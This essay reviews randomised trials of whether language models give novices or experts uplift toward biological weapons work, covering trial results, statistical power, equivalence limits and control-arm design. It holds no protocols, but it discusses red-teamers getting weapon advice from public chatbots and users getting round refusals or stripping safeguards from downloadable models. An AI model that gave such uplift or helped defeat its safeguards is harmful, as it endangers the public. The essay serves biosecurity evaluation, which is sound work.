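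The original coding overstated how many people in the model arm had a workable plan. It counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had the wrong pieces and 4 more had the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Since 12 people finished the task, the success rate at the bench was up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original coding.

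This correction is important because it attributes much of the failure to planning, where a model ought to be most useful, rather than to laboratory work. But the 41% probably overestimates how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly, because people who did may also have been more careful at the bench. The coding also uses the last attempt, so someone who started with the right plan, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.

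The figures also cover only the model arm. They show that poor plans held people back, but the internet-only arm finished cloning at about the same rate without advice from a model. We would need the same breakdown for both arms to tell whether using the models led to better or worse plans than searching did.

### Why strong test scores did not carry over

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who used models had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer, and the laboratory trial found no comparable effect. The measures explain part of the difference. When 55% of people succeed at cell culture with the internet alone, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.8. The primary outcome left more room for improvement but had too few completions to measure it well. Even so, the top of its confidence interval is 2.62, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

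The age of the models also can't explain why they did so much better on tests than in the laboratory. Both trials used models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5, and by then o3 was already beating 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Newer models may well do better in a laboratory, which is a reason to repeat the trial.

Tacit knowledge is the most familiar explanation, and *From Protocol to Pipette* takes the two trials together as a sign that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. YouTube's popularity fits this view, but the results for individual tasks fit it less well. Most people managed cell culture, even though it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Cloning had a large cognitive component, and about half of those who requested materials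 for it ended up with an unworkable plan.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank tacit laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that an unsupervised person can learn manual techniques in weeks, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial gave participants 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That is roughly enough for the manual techniques but far too little for expert judgement, which would explain why success was common in cell culture and rare in the harder tasks. Jia and colleagues also work at SecureBio, and Mak contributed to the analysis of the chat logs, so the two pieces aren't independent.

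A novice may also not recognise a bad answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons scientists, points out in the Hindustan Times article that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is wrong. In the cloning task, participants could have their DNA sequenced and get the results within a day. They could learn from these that something had gone wrong, but not necessarily which piece of advice was to blame.

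But novices taking a written test can't spot errors either, and models helped them a great deal. The more important difference may be who asks the question. Experts write the test questions, with the right terms and the relevant details, and a novice can paste them into the model. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice a problem, work out what matters and describe it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse than 2026 models on low-quality prompts, which supports this explanation.

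A closely related possibility is that weak elicitation limited the uplift and that better training would have increased it. In a 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, stresses that a trial measures a model's ability combined with participants' skill in using it. In the model arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. However, participants who uploaded more images were no more successful at cell culture, and Righetti says more data are needed to know whether images help.

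Novices' difficulty in describing their problems and bad advice on cloning seem to explain more of the gap than poor manual skill does. The evidence is strongest for cloning. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of virus production, where practical skill may have mattered more.

### Repeating the trial

The explanations lead to different predictions about newer models. If the main obstacle is a lack of manual skill, better answers will help only a little, but if it is wrong advice, uplift could rise quickly as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the logs, and expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Torres also thinks newer models are less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. However, correct advice in a re-run of an old conversation doesn't show that a novice could use it to finish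 the task.

After learning the result, forecasters expected little change if Active Site repeated the trial. They predicted that 7% of the model arm would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in an arm of 77. Such close agreement is surprising because the group's median forecast for the first trial had been five times too high. It may mostly reflect the result they had just seen.

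The result also made the forecasters slightly less worried, though they treated it as far from decisive. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without.

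In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later that year. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing further trials as a future prospect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

The first trial of this kind cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. In the METR essay, Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. This works only if the company can still change how people use the model, as Righetti acknowledges, and a company can't take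 back a model it has published for anyone to download.

A repeat with novices would also leave out the people who may have the most to gain. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have a better chance of benefiting. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because people who already know the field can ask more precise questions and catch a model's mistakes. They found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect on cell culture, but they couldn't test this properly because all their participants were beginners at the bench. Torres says there is still no good data on whether models most help experienced laboratory workers or highly skilled AI users. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at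 original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

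## What a non-significant difference rules out

RAND, OpenAI and Active Site all reported main results that were not statistically significant. Such a result does not establish that there was no effect, and its confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data.

The usual interval for a difference between two averages extends equally far on both sides of the observed difference, so an interval that includes zero also includes twice the observed difference. The experts in OpenAI's trial scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy with GPT-4, but OpenAI could not exclude zero after correcting for multiple comparisons. By the same standard, it could not exclude a gain of 1.76 points, which fits the data as well as zero does.

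### An interval for the RAND trial

Mouton and colleagues reported that teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower for viability on a 9-point scale, with a t-value of −0.49. They gave no confidence interval, but we can work one out. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so:

standard error = 0.22 / 0.49 ≈ 0.45

A 95% interval extends a certain number of standard errors either side of the difference. That number depends on the degrees of freedom, which for 12 teams in two groups is 12 − 2 = 10. The multiplier is then 2.23:

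−0.22 ± 2.23 × 0.45 ≈ −1.2 to +0.8

The data are therefore compatible with the models having made plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have been sizeable, raising the internet-only average from 3.5, halfway between "untenable" and "problematic", to 4.3.

The models would have had to add about 3.5 points to make the average plan "satisfactory", and an effect that large is far outside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models, with their refusals, did not turn ordinary teams into competent planners, but weak evidence that they did not help at all.

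Using 10 degrees of freedom assumes that scores were equally spread in the two groups, but the standard deviation was about 1.0 among teams with a model and 0.6 among those without. The reported t-value matches a version of the test that allows for unequal spread, which gives almost the same interval. If we assume equal spread and recalculate the standard error from the team scores, the interval becomes −1.4 to +1.0. Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario gives −1.3 to +0.9. Four control teams are too few to show which assumption is right, so the upper end is best read as between 0.8 and 1.

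The observed gap had to be roughly one point to reach significance, which is the size of change Mouton and colleagues thought they could detect. If the true effect were one point, the trial would miss it about half the time by chance. For the usual 80% power, the true effect would have to be about 1.4 points.

They also say that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. This looks too low, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The study would need about 16 times as many teams for a difference of 0.22 to reach significance. For 80% power, it would need about 34 times as many, or about 400 teams of three.

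Walsh notes that the same gaps in score could have been significant with more participants. However, a larger trial would probably not find the same gaps. It would estimate them more precisely, and the new estimates might be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

### The cost of rare success

When the outcome is success or failure, the number of people a trial needs depends heavily on how common success is. The standard approximation is:

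n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

The same formula gives these results for other success rates:

| Internet only | With a model | People needed per arm |
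| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |

Three of the four rows describe a doubling, but the number of people needed ranges from 40 to 2,300. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the absolute gap, and doubling a low success rate produces only a small gap. Fisher's exact test, which suits rare outcomes better, needs roughly 10 to 15% more people.

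Active Site's laboratory trial had fewer than 80 people per arm. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, so it would have missed an effect that large about one time in four. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 430 people per arm would cost over $10 million. If the tasks were closer to real weapons work, it would also mean teaching 860 people something dangerous.

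### When nobody succeeds

A floor effect is the extreme case. If all n people with a model fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at the 95% level, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When nobody succeeds in a trial of about ten people, the true success rate could still be one in five or even one in four. For exactly ten people, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 26%. None of the 12 biologists who had Claude Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, which gives a limit of 22%. None of RAND's eight main teams with a model wrote a satisfactory plan, which gives a limit of 31%.

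These limits depend only on whether each plan failed, not on how close it came to working. A success rate of 26% is much less believable if every plan was hopeless than if several were one mistake away from working. Converting graded scores to pass or fail discards that difference. OpenAI tried several pass marks for accuracy and found that 9 and 10 were useless for every task except ideation, because so few people reached them. At 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 passed more often than experts without it. Across all five tasks the effect was moderately large, though still not significant.

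Recording only whether people pass, instead of their scores, can more than triple the number of people a trial needs. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. A trial that compares average scores needs about 63 people per arm to detect this with 80% power. If the researchers record only whether people pass, and set the mark so that 5% of the control group do, the same improvement raises the pass rate to about 13%, and the trial needs about 210 people per arm.

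Even a graded scale can miss a large relative gain when average scores are near zero. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties. Their minimum gain of a tenth of the scale meant ten percentage points on this measure. But the lower-scoring of the two expert panels gave biological plans written with the model an average of only 2.6%, so the gain on that panel's ratings could not have reached ten points, even if the model had made success many times more likely. Other measures in the study, including accuracy and completeness at each stage of the plan, had more room for a gain.

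Partial credit counts progress that may not lead to success. Researchers therefore need evidence that the intermediate steps predict the final outcome, and a trial in which almost nobody completes the task can't provide it.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Hong and colleagues recommend step-by-step measures as a template for later trials, although their own step-by-step analysis was exploratory. A researcher disappointed by a null result can usually find another way to score the same work, and each extra measure adds another chance of a false positive.

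*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name a single primary outcome beforehand, or a composite with justified weights, and not look for new measures after a null result. The composite seems better for difficult biological tasks. A registered score that gives, say, half its weight to finishing the task and half to intermediate steps would be less vulnerable to a floor effect, and nobody could suspect the researchers of choosing it for its result.

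An exploratory finding is still useful as a hypothesis. If the next laboratory trial preregisters step-by-step progress as its primary outcome and finds the same pattern, that will be far stronger evidence than the same result from a second unplanned analysis.

### Naming the largest tolerable uplift

To show that a model gives little or no uplift, researchers have to reverse the usual test. An ordinary trial starts from the assumption of no effect and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is too large to tolerate. It has three steps:

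1. Before the trial, name the largest uplift that would be acceptable.
2. Run the trial and calculate the confidence interval for the uplift.
3. Conclude that the uplift is tolerable only if the upper end of the interval lies below the named limit.

Full equivalence testing also sets a lower limit, but only the upper limit matters here. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, and a small, noisy trial can't meet that burden by accident because its interval will be too wide.

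In RAND's trial, the upper end of the interval was about +0.8 points. The trial would have passed with a limit of one point, though only just if we assume equal spread, and failed with a limit of half a point. In Active Site's trial, the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio was 2.62, so the trial would have passed with a limit of 3 and failed with a limit of 2. Neither team named a limit in advance, and choosing one after seeing the results would prove nothing.

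Showing that a model adds little requires a large trial. Suppose 5% of people succeed with or without the model. A trial needs about 300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% confidence interval, that the model adds less than five percentage points. If the limit is two points, it needs nearly 1,900 per arm.

Gupta and colleagues set a limit in advance, a tenth of the scale, but they used it to establish uplift, not to rule it out. They required a gain of at least that size, significant after a Bonferroni correction, in both the comparison of plans that people wrote from scratch and the comparison of plans that they revised with the model. If the true gain on some measure were exactly a tenth of the scale, the observed gain would fall short about half the time in each comparison, however large the trial. The study's finding of no material uplift in biology therefore doesn't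 show that the uplift was below a tenth of the scale, which would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below a tenth.

### No agreed limit

The usefulness of an equivalence test depends on its limit, and researchers have not agreed on one. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would probably change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. Two years later, Hong and colleagues still described an "absence of consensus", citing work by the Frontier Model Forum among others. *Principles and Guidelines* describes the same problem in trials of AI in general.

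The limits that do exist can give opposite verdicts. Anthropic's lower threshold was a ratio of 2.8, while Gupta and colleagues required a difference of a tenth of the scale. Imagine two trials that measure success rates:

| Invented trial | Internet only | With a model | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard task | 2% | 8% | 4.0 | 6 points |
| Easier task | 25% | 37% | 1.5 | 12 points |

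The hard task exceeds only the limit for the ratio, and the easier task exceeds only the limit for the difference.

A limit on either scale needs an argument connecting it to real-world harm. The argument has to cover how many people might try, how often they would succeed without a model, how well the trial's task stands in for the real one, and how much damage a success would do. These are judgements about risk that the trial's own data can't settle. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a trial what its possible results would imply. The forecasters who predicted Active Site's results did something similar when they estimated how a much larger effect in a repeat trial would change the chance of a catastrophic outbreak. Answers to such questions would be rough, but they could provide the basis for a limit.

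### Missed dangers and false alarms

Until there is an agreed limit, most trials will go on using ordinary significance tests, and researchers will have to decide how strict to make them. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Take a trial with 150 people per arm and a model that raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. With a one-sided test, the approximate error rates are:

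| Significance threshold | Chance of missing this uplift | Chance of a false alarm if there is none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's view that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm is a reason to favour the top of the table. Missing a danger could mean releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic, whereas a false alarm might mean another trial or a few months of unnecessary safeguards.

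The case for the strict thresholds at the bottom of the table is that looser tests will flag too many harmless models as dangerous. A developer that tested ten harmless models at the 20% level would have an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, even with only one measure per trial. *Principles and Guidelines* justifies its 0.5% threshold by arguing that the field is young and early false positives set bad precedents. Paskov and colleagues warn that a weak study can create false confidence or lead to needlessly burdensome obligations. For example, filters that block dangerous questions about viruses also block some legitimate ones. People who have seen several false alarms may also ignore the next one.

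Which side is right depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on what share of the tested models really give uplift. Moving from the 5% threshold to 20% prevents 29 misses for every 100 models with the effect in the table, and adds 15 false alarms for every 100 harmless ones. If half of all models have the effect, the looser test is better as long as a miss is more than about half as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in ten does, a miss has to be about five times as bad as a false alarm for the looser test to be better.

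I think the looser test is better for deciding on safeguards. A pandemic is much more than five times as bad as an unnecessary filter, and after the results of the past two years it would be odd to think uplift is very rare. The 0.5% threshold is better suited to trials of AI in education and office work, which *Principles and Guidelines* also covers and where the usual mistake is to announce a benefit that isn't there. In a safety trial, the same threshold would give the model in the table an 82% chance of passing. The guidelines do soften this by having researchers treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, so a p-value of 3% would count as "suggestive" and not simply be dismissed.

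Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed observation to hypothesis tests and reject the choice altogether. They argue that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. Detailed description is useful, as the chat logs from the laboratory trial showed, but developers do face yes-or-no decisions. Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, and a description without an estimate of the effect would have been a poor basis for that decision.

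### Planning a trial that can give a useful null

Recent guidance is more consistent about reporting than about error rates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally recommends that developers state what an uplift trial does and does not have the power to show, especially when it is small. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for effect sizes with 95% intervals and exact p-values, and for averages, standard deviations and group sizes, so that others can combine the results of several trials. RAND's 2024 report already met part of this standard, and because it printed every team's score, anyone can calculate the missing interval.

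*Principles and Guidelines* also gives the most specific advice on planning. It recommends that researchers state the smallest effect their trial can detect and the smallest that would matter in practice, and run pilots to check for floor effects. If they have no better information, they should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.5% threshold and 80% power, that requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm, more than in any of the biological trials described so far. The paper suggests considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect, but doesn't explain how to choose the equivalence limit. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves trials.

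In a RAND-led study, Paskov and colleagues deliberately left statistical validity out of their framework because practitioners mostly raised other problems. Even so, one practitioner advised estimating the size of an effect instead of relying only on a test of its direction, and others recommended measuring parts of a task separately. Government guidance, as other papers describe it, deals more with realism. Gupta and colleagues cite advice from NIST, the US standards agency, that evaluations should resemble how people are expected to use a model.

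Paskov and colleagues also recommend that policy rest on several studies with complementary designs. Together, five trials of 80 people per arm could detect effects that none of them could detect alone, but only if they measure similar things in similar ways and publish their null results.

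## How the conditions in each arm shape the result

Measured uplift depends on what researchers let each arm use, whom they recruit and how long people have. Anything that hinders the internet-only arm makes uplift look larger, while anything that hinders the model arm makes it look smaller. The main trials differed in nearly all of these conditions:

| Trial | What the internet-only arm could use | Refusals and safeguards | Participants | Time | Graded work |
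| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | English-language websites, but no print or dark web | Frequent refusals from LLM A, fewer from LLM B | 12 teams of three | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Attack plan |
| OpenAI | Websites, and search without generative AI | Few refusals for experts, more for students | 50 experts and 50 students, working alone | Up to 5 hours | Five written tasks |
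| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Basic internet resources | Safeguards removed | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to two days | Plan for acquiring a weapon |
| Zhang and colleagues | Websites, and search without AI summaries | Some refusals | 57 novices | 90 minutes for most questions, up to 13 hours for the longest task | Test answers and code |
| Hong and colleagues | Websites, videos and read-only forums, but no AI summaries, email or messaging | Safety classifiers off | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions | Laboratory results |
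| Gupta and colleagues (biology) | Websites, through a traditional search engine | Unreleased version of the model | 139 non-experts | Six hours, plus four for those who revised a plan | Attack plan |

### Books, forums and other people

Mouton and colleagues barred every team from using print, the dark web and foreign-language sources, and Hong and colleagues barred every team from asking other people for help. But these rules probably hindered the internet-only arm more. Language models learn from books and from text in many languages, so teams with a model could recover some of the missing material. A chatbot can also answer beginners' questions that someone on a forum would otherwise answer.

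Restrictions on the control arm tend to inflate measured uplift. This makes the null results of both trials slightly more convincing, because neither team found a clear benefit even with these restrictions. Nobody has measured how much difference the restrictions make.

Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice who learns without outside help, and their rules suit that purpose. But a real novice could post a question or email a scientist. A more realistic trial would let both arms do this and give only one of them the AI. That trial would be harder to control, because some participants would find a helpful expert while others got no reply, and some replies might be pasted from a chatbot.

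### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Keeping people away from AI is easier for five hours than for eight weeks. OpenAI told its control group that using any generative AI, including the AI built into search engines, would disqualify them. Its experts worked on site without their phones while a supervisor watched their screens. Zhang and colleagues had people use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. They also logged all model use on their own platform, but not use elsewhere.

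Besides filtering out AI tools, Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms. They told participants not to study the tasks at home but couldn't enforce this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists after-hours AI use as a known problem for control groups. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm reported some use of AI for the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

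A simple formula shows how much this kind of leakage matters. Let E be the average effect of using a model, and let u_T and u_C be the shares of the model arm and the control arm who use one. Then:

measured difference ≈ (u_T − u_C) × E

In the laboratory trial, two of the 77 people in the model arm left within 48 hours without using a model, so u_T was at most 97%. If we count all four people in the control arm who reported using AI as full users, u_C was 5%. The gap of 13.6 percentage points in cell culture would then imply an effect of about 14.7 points, so the reported leakage barely changes the estimate. But people may not admit to breaking the rules. If 30% of the control arm had secretly used a model as much as the model arm did, the true effect would be about 20 points.

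### What can hold the model arm back

The same formula applies to people who have a model but ignore it. If one in ten never opens it, the measured difference is 10% smaller than the effect on those who use it. OpenAI accepted this because real attackers might also wrongly dismiss a model as useless.

Refusals and missing tools also lower the model arm's results, as they may have done in the RAND and OpenAI trials. Even the most permissive trials had limits. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, allowed participants only one request an hour to Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

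Most participants also had little training in using the models. Mouton and colleagues gave each team a two-page introduction to its model. The training in the laboratory trial covered features such as image analysis but used no examples from the study's own tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that later trials train people more thoroughly and more often. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that even a change to the user interface could raise or lower uplift.

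The available models also change during long trials. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before their trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about either model.

All of these conditions make a trial understate what a model could do with skilled users and no safeguards. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the trial is for. A trial of a public model with ordinary users is a reasonable guide to what such users can do with it now. But a model may stay in use for years while people get better at using it and find ways round its refusals, so someone deciding whether to release it needs to know what more practised users could do with it. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

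### Longer answers and stricter graders

Grading can push measured uplift in either direction. Graders who reward detail, as in OpenAI's completeness scores, may partly be rewarding a model's wordiness. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the notes people wrote with models were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear.

Gupta and colleagues told graders they could give a high completeness score to a plan in brief bullet points if they were fairly sure the writer could have added the detail with more time. This removes some of the advantage of wordiness, but it could also hide real uplift if graders credit people in the control arm with knowledge they don't have.

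The graders also had to score each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. Unlike OpenAI's stricter accuracy scores, this approach can detect help with a late stage even when the whole plan would fail, so early mistakes are a less likely explanation for the null result in biology.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

"Novice" means different things in different trials. Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed university-level course in a relevant area of biology, because they thought people with no training could not act on a model's instructions. Most of the ten humanities and social science graduates who took Zhang and colleagues' written tests would probably not have qualified. People who know less have more room to improve on a written test, which may be one reason for the large effect in the Zhang trial. In a laboratory, knowing less can reduce the improvement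 if people can't use the advice they get.

Gupta and colleagues also excluded experts because experts can already plan an attack without a model, so including them would inflate measured uplift. A second reason was that most companies' safety frameworks focus on whether a model lets people pose a threat who otherwise could not.

The first reason doesn't work for a randomised trial with experts in both arms, because their existing skill raises the control arm's results too. If experts already do well without the model, it has less room to help, which reduces measured uplift. The second reason describes the frameworks fairly, but leaves open whether they address the right question.

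One reason to test experts is that they may benefit from a model long before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If companies wait until novices succeed, they may miss years in which the model was already helping more capable people. Past attacks also give some reason to worry about trained attackers. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US government biodefence researcher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, yet Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of its biological attacks to a poor understanding of the bacterium. A model might well supply that kind of knowledge.

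The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The number of extra successful attacks depends on how many people try and on how much the model raises each person's chance of success. Suppose a country has 300 million people, including 200,000 biologists with doctorates, and one person in a million would attempt a mass killing. That gives about 300 potential attackers in the general population and 0.2 among the biologists. Raising each novice attacker's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would add about 0.3 successful attacks, while taking every expert attacker from certain failure to certain success would add only 0.2.

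No feasible trial could detect a change that small, so a null result with novices can't show that they are less of a concern than experts. But the calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to attack and would do equal damage, and an expert might produce something much worse. It also assumes that a novice has some chance of completing every stage. If lack of materials or practical skill stops nearly all novices, better advice may make almost no difference.

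These arguments make a good case for testing people with partial training, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience. Such people are much more numerous than specialists and have less to learn than beginners. Most trials so far have recruited either beginners or specialists, although some of OpenAI's students may have been partially trained.

Experts differ widely, which makes small trials noisy. Comparing each person with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did in their written tests, reduces this noise. In a crossover design, everyone does one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half start with the model so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

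Gupta and colleagues also had a crossover group, but everyone in it made a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Any improvement therefore reflects both the model and four more hours of work, which raises the measured uplift.

### Teams and individuals

Team members can divide the work and give each other help that a person working alone might get from a model. In RAND's cells, a teammate with biology experience probably reduced how much the model could add, while one with LLM experience should have helped the team get more from it. Using teams could therefore raise or lower the measured uplift.

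OpenAI tested individuals because lone attackers have carried out biological attacks and are hard to identify, but it also planned to study groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat uplift to groups and institutions as a separate question that needs its own studies. Such studies are expensive because scoring people in teams of three gives a trial only one result per team.

Individual ability also matters, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that a model made up for a lack of it in cell culture. Higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were associated with higher odds of success, by a factor of 1.95 in the internet-only arm and 1.84 in the model arm, a difference well within chance (p = 0.90). Hong and colleagues also found no clear evidence that people with more LLM experience gained more from the model (p = 0.12), though the trial was too small to rule this out.

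### Deadlines

The later checkpoints in Zhang and colleagues' trial suggest that the benefit of a model takes time to build up. A short trial may end before that happens, which lowers measured uplift.

A deadline can also exaggerate uplift. If a model makes people faster without making them more capable, more of the model arm will finish in time, which raises that arm's success rate. In the laboratory trial, people with models finished cell culture sooner, and the gap in success rates might have narrowed if the trial had run for another month. An attacker has no fixed deadline, although working faster would still save money and leave less time for someone to notice.

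The time limit seems to have mattered less in OpenAI's trial, where only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish. But people who finish early may not have done all they could, especially when they have no reason to keep checking their work.

### A control group without AI in 2026

When RAND and OpenAI ran their trials, searching the internet without AI was still normal. In 2026, search engines routinely put an AI-written answer above the links, and anyone can download a capable model. An internet-only arm that blocks both represents conditions most people no longer work in.

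Researchers can fix the baseline at an earlier date, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's choice of "2023 level online resources". This lets them compare trials from different years. If they leave AI search summaries on, measured uplift may fall from one year to the next simply because search has improved, and a search company may change its summaries halfway through a trial.

However, nobody can fully recreate the internet of 2023. Websites now contain AI-written text, and participants have already learned things from chatbots. Both probably help the control arm a little and so reduce measured uplift.

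The baseline also affects how to read the results of Gupta and colleagues. They define uplift as improvement over "other publicly available research or tools", which by 2026 would include public chatbots, but their control group had a traditional search engine. A stronger control group would probably have reduced the gap. This makes the lack of material uplift in biology more convincing, but the uplift they found in the radiological domain might have been smaller against a public model. Their comparison of safety frameworks shows that Meta includes "existing AI" in its baseline, along with textbooks and the internet.

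### Two kinds of uplift

There are really two quantities here. One is uplift over search without AI, and the other is uplift over the models that people can already use. Anthropic's 2025 trial illustrates the difference, because it had an internet-only group and groups with two different models:

- Claude Opus 4 against the internet alone: 63 / 25 ≈ 2.5
- Claude Opus 4 against Claude Sonnet 4: 63 / 42 = 1.5

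Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, so Sonnet 4 was not yet public when the trial took place. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already public, and its ratio to the internet-only group was 1.53. If the same control group applies to both Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 3.7 was about 1.65 (2.53 / 1.53). Anthropic's 2.53 is therefore a reasonable measure of how much more Opus 4 helped than a search engine, but it overstates what releasing Opus 4 would add for someone who could already get help from Sonnet 3.7.

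Anthropic tested these models without safeguards, whereas the public version of Sonnet 3.7 would have refused some of the requests. Developers deciding whether to release a model should compare it with the help people can actually get, including from downloadable models that have been modified to stop refusing requests.

Different decisions need different comparisons:

| Decision | Control arm | Model arm |
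| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether AI as a whole has made misuse easier, for example when a government considers stricter checks on DNA orders | Search without AI | The best models people can get |
| Whether to release a new model, and with what safeguards | Search and the models already available | The same, plus the new model with its planned safeguards |
| Whether to let anyone download a model | Search and the best downloadable models | The same, plus the new model with its refusals removed |
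| Whether a model's safeguards work | The model with safeguards | The same model without them |

If each of five successive models gives people 1.3 times the success rate of the one before, no single release looks alarming compared with existing models, but the fifth model gives 3.7 times the original rate. Similarly, if two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other offers, even though people with neither model would do much worse.

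A trial with three arms would measure both kinds of uplift. Participants in the first arm would have search without AI, those in the second would also have the models already available, and those in the third would have the new model as well. But the gap between two models is usually smaller than the gap between a model and a search engine, which makes it harder to detect. In Anthropic's trial, the gap was 21 percentage points between models and 38 between a model and search. If scores varied by a similar amount, detecting the smaller gap would take about three times as many people.

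## What the trials say about the claim that it is already public

In April 2026, experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several public chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. But an answer could consist entirely of public information and still help someone do harm, so it matters whether the evidence shows only that the information is public or also that the chatbot's answer adds no help.

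### The facts are mostly public

The RAND and OpenAI trials support the claim that the facts are public for the models of 2023. RAND's researchers judged that the worrying answers in their logs generally matched what was online, and OpenAI was surprised by how much its participants could find by searching. Neither team reported checking every answer against public sources, but nothing in either trial suggests that the models provided information that wasn't public.

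The claim has exceptions, and newer models have probably added to them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that the virology troubleshooting test uses questions whose answers people aren't supposed to be able to find online. Models now do well on that test, so they can give practical advice that may not exist online in any usable form. They can also come up with ideas that are not already public, at least in ordinary research. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its scientists, in blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, preferred those of Mythos 5 to those of its Opus models about 80% of the time. A laboratory working independently on the same problem then found evidence for one of Mythos 5's hypotheses.

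### Search does not always do as well

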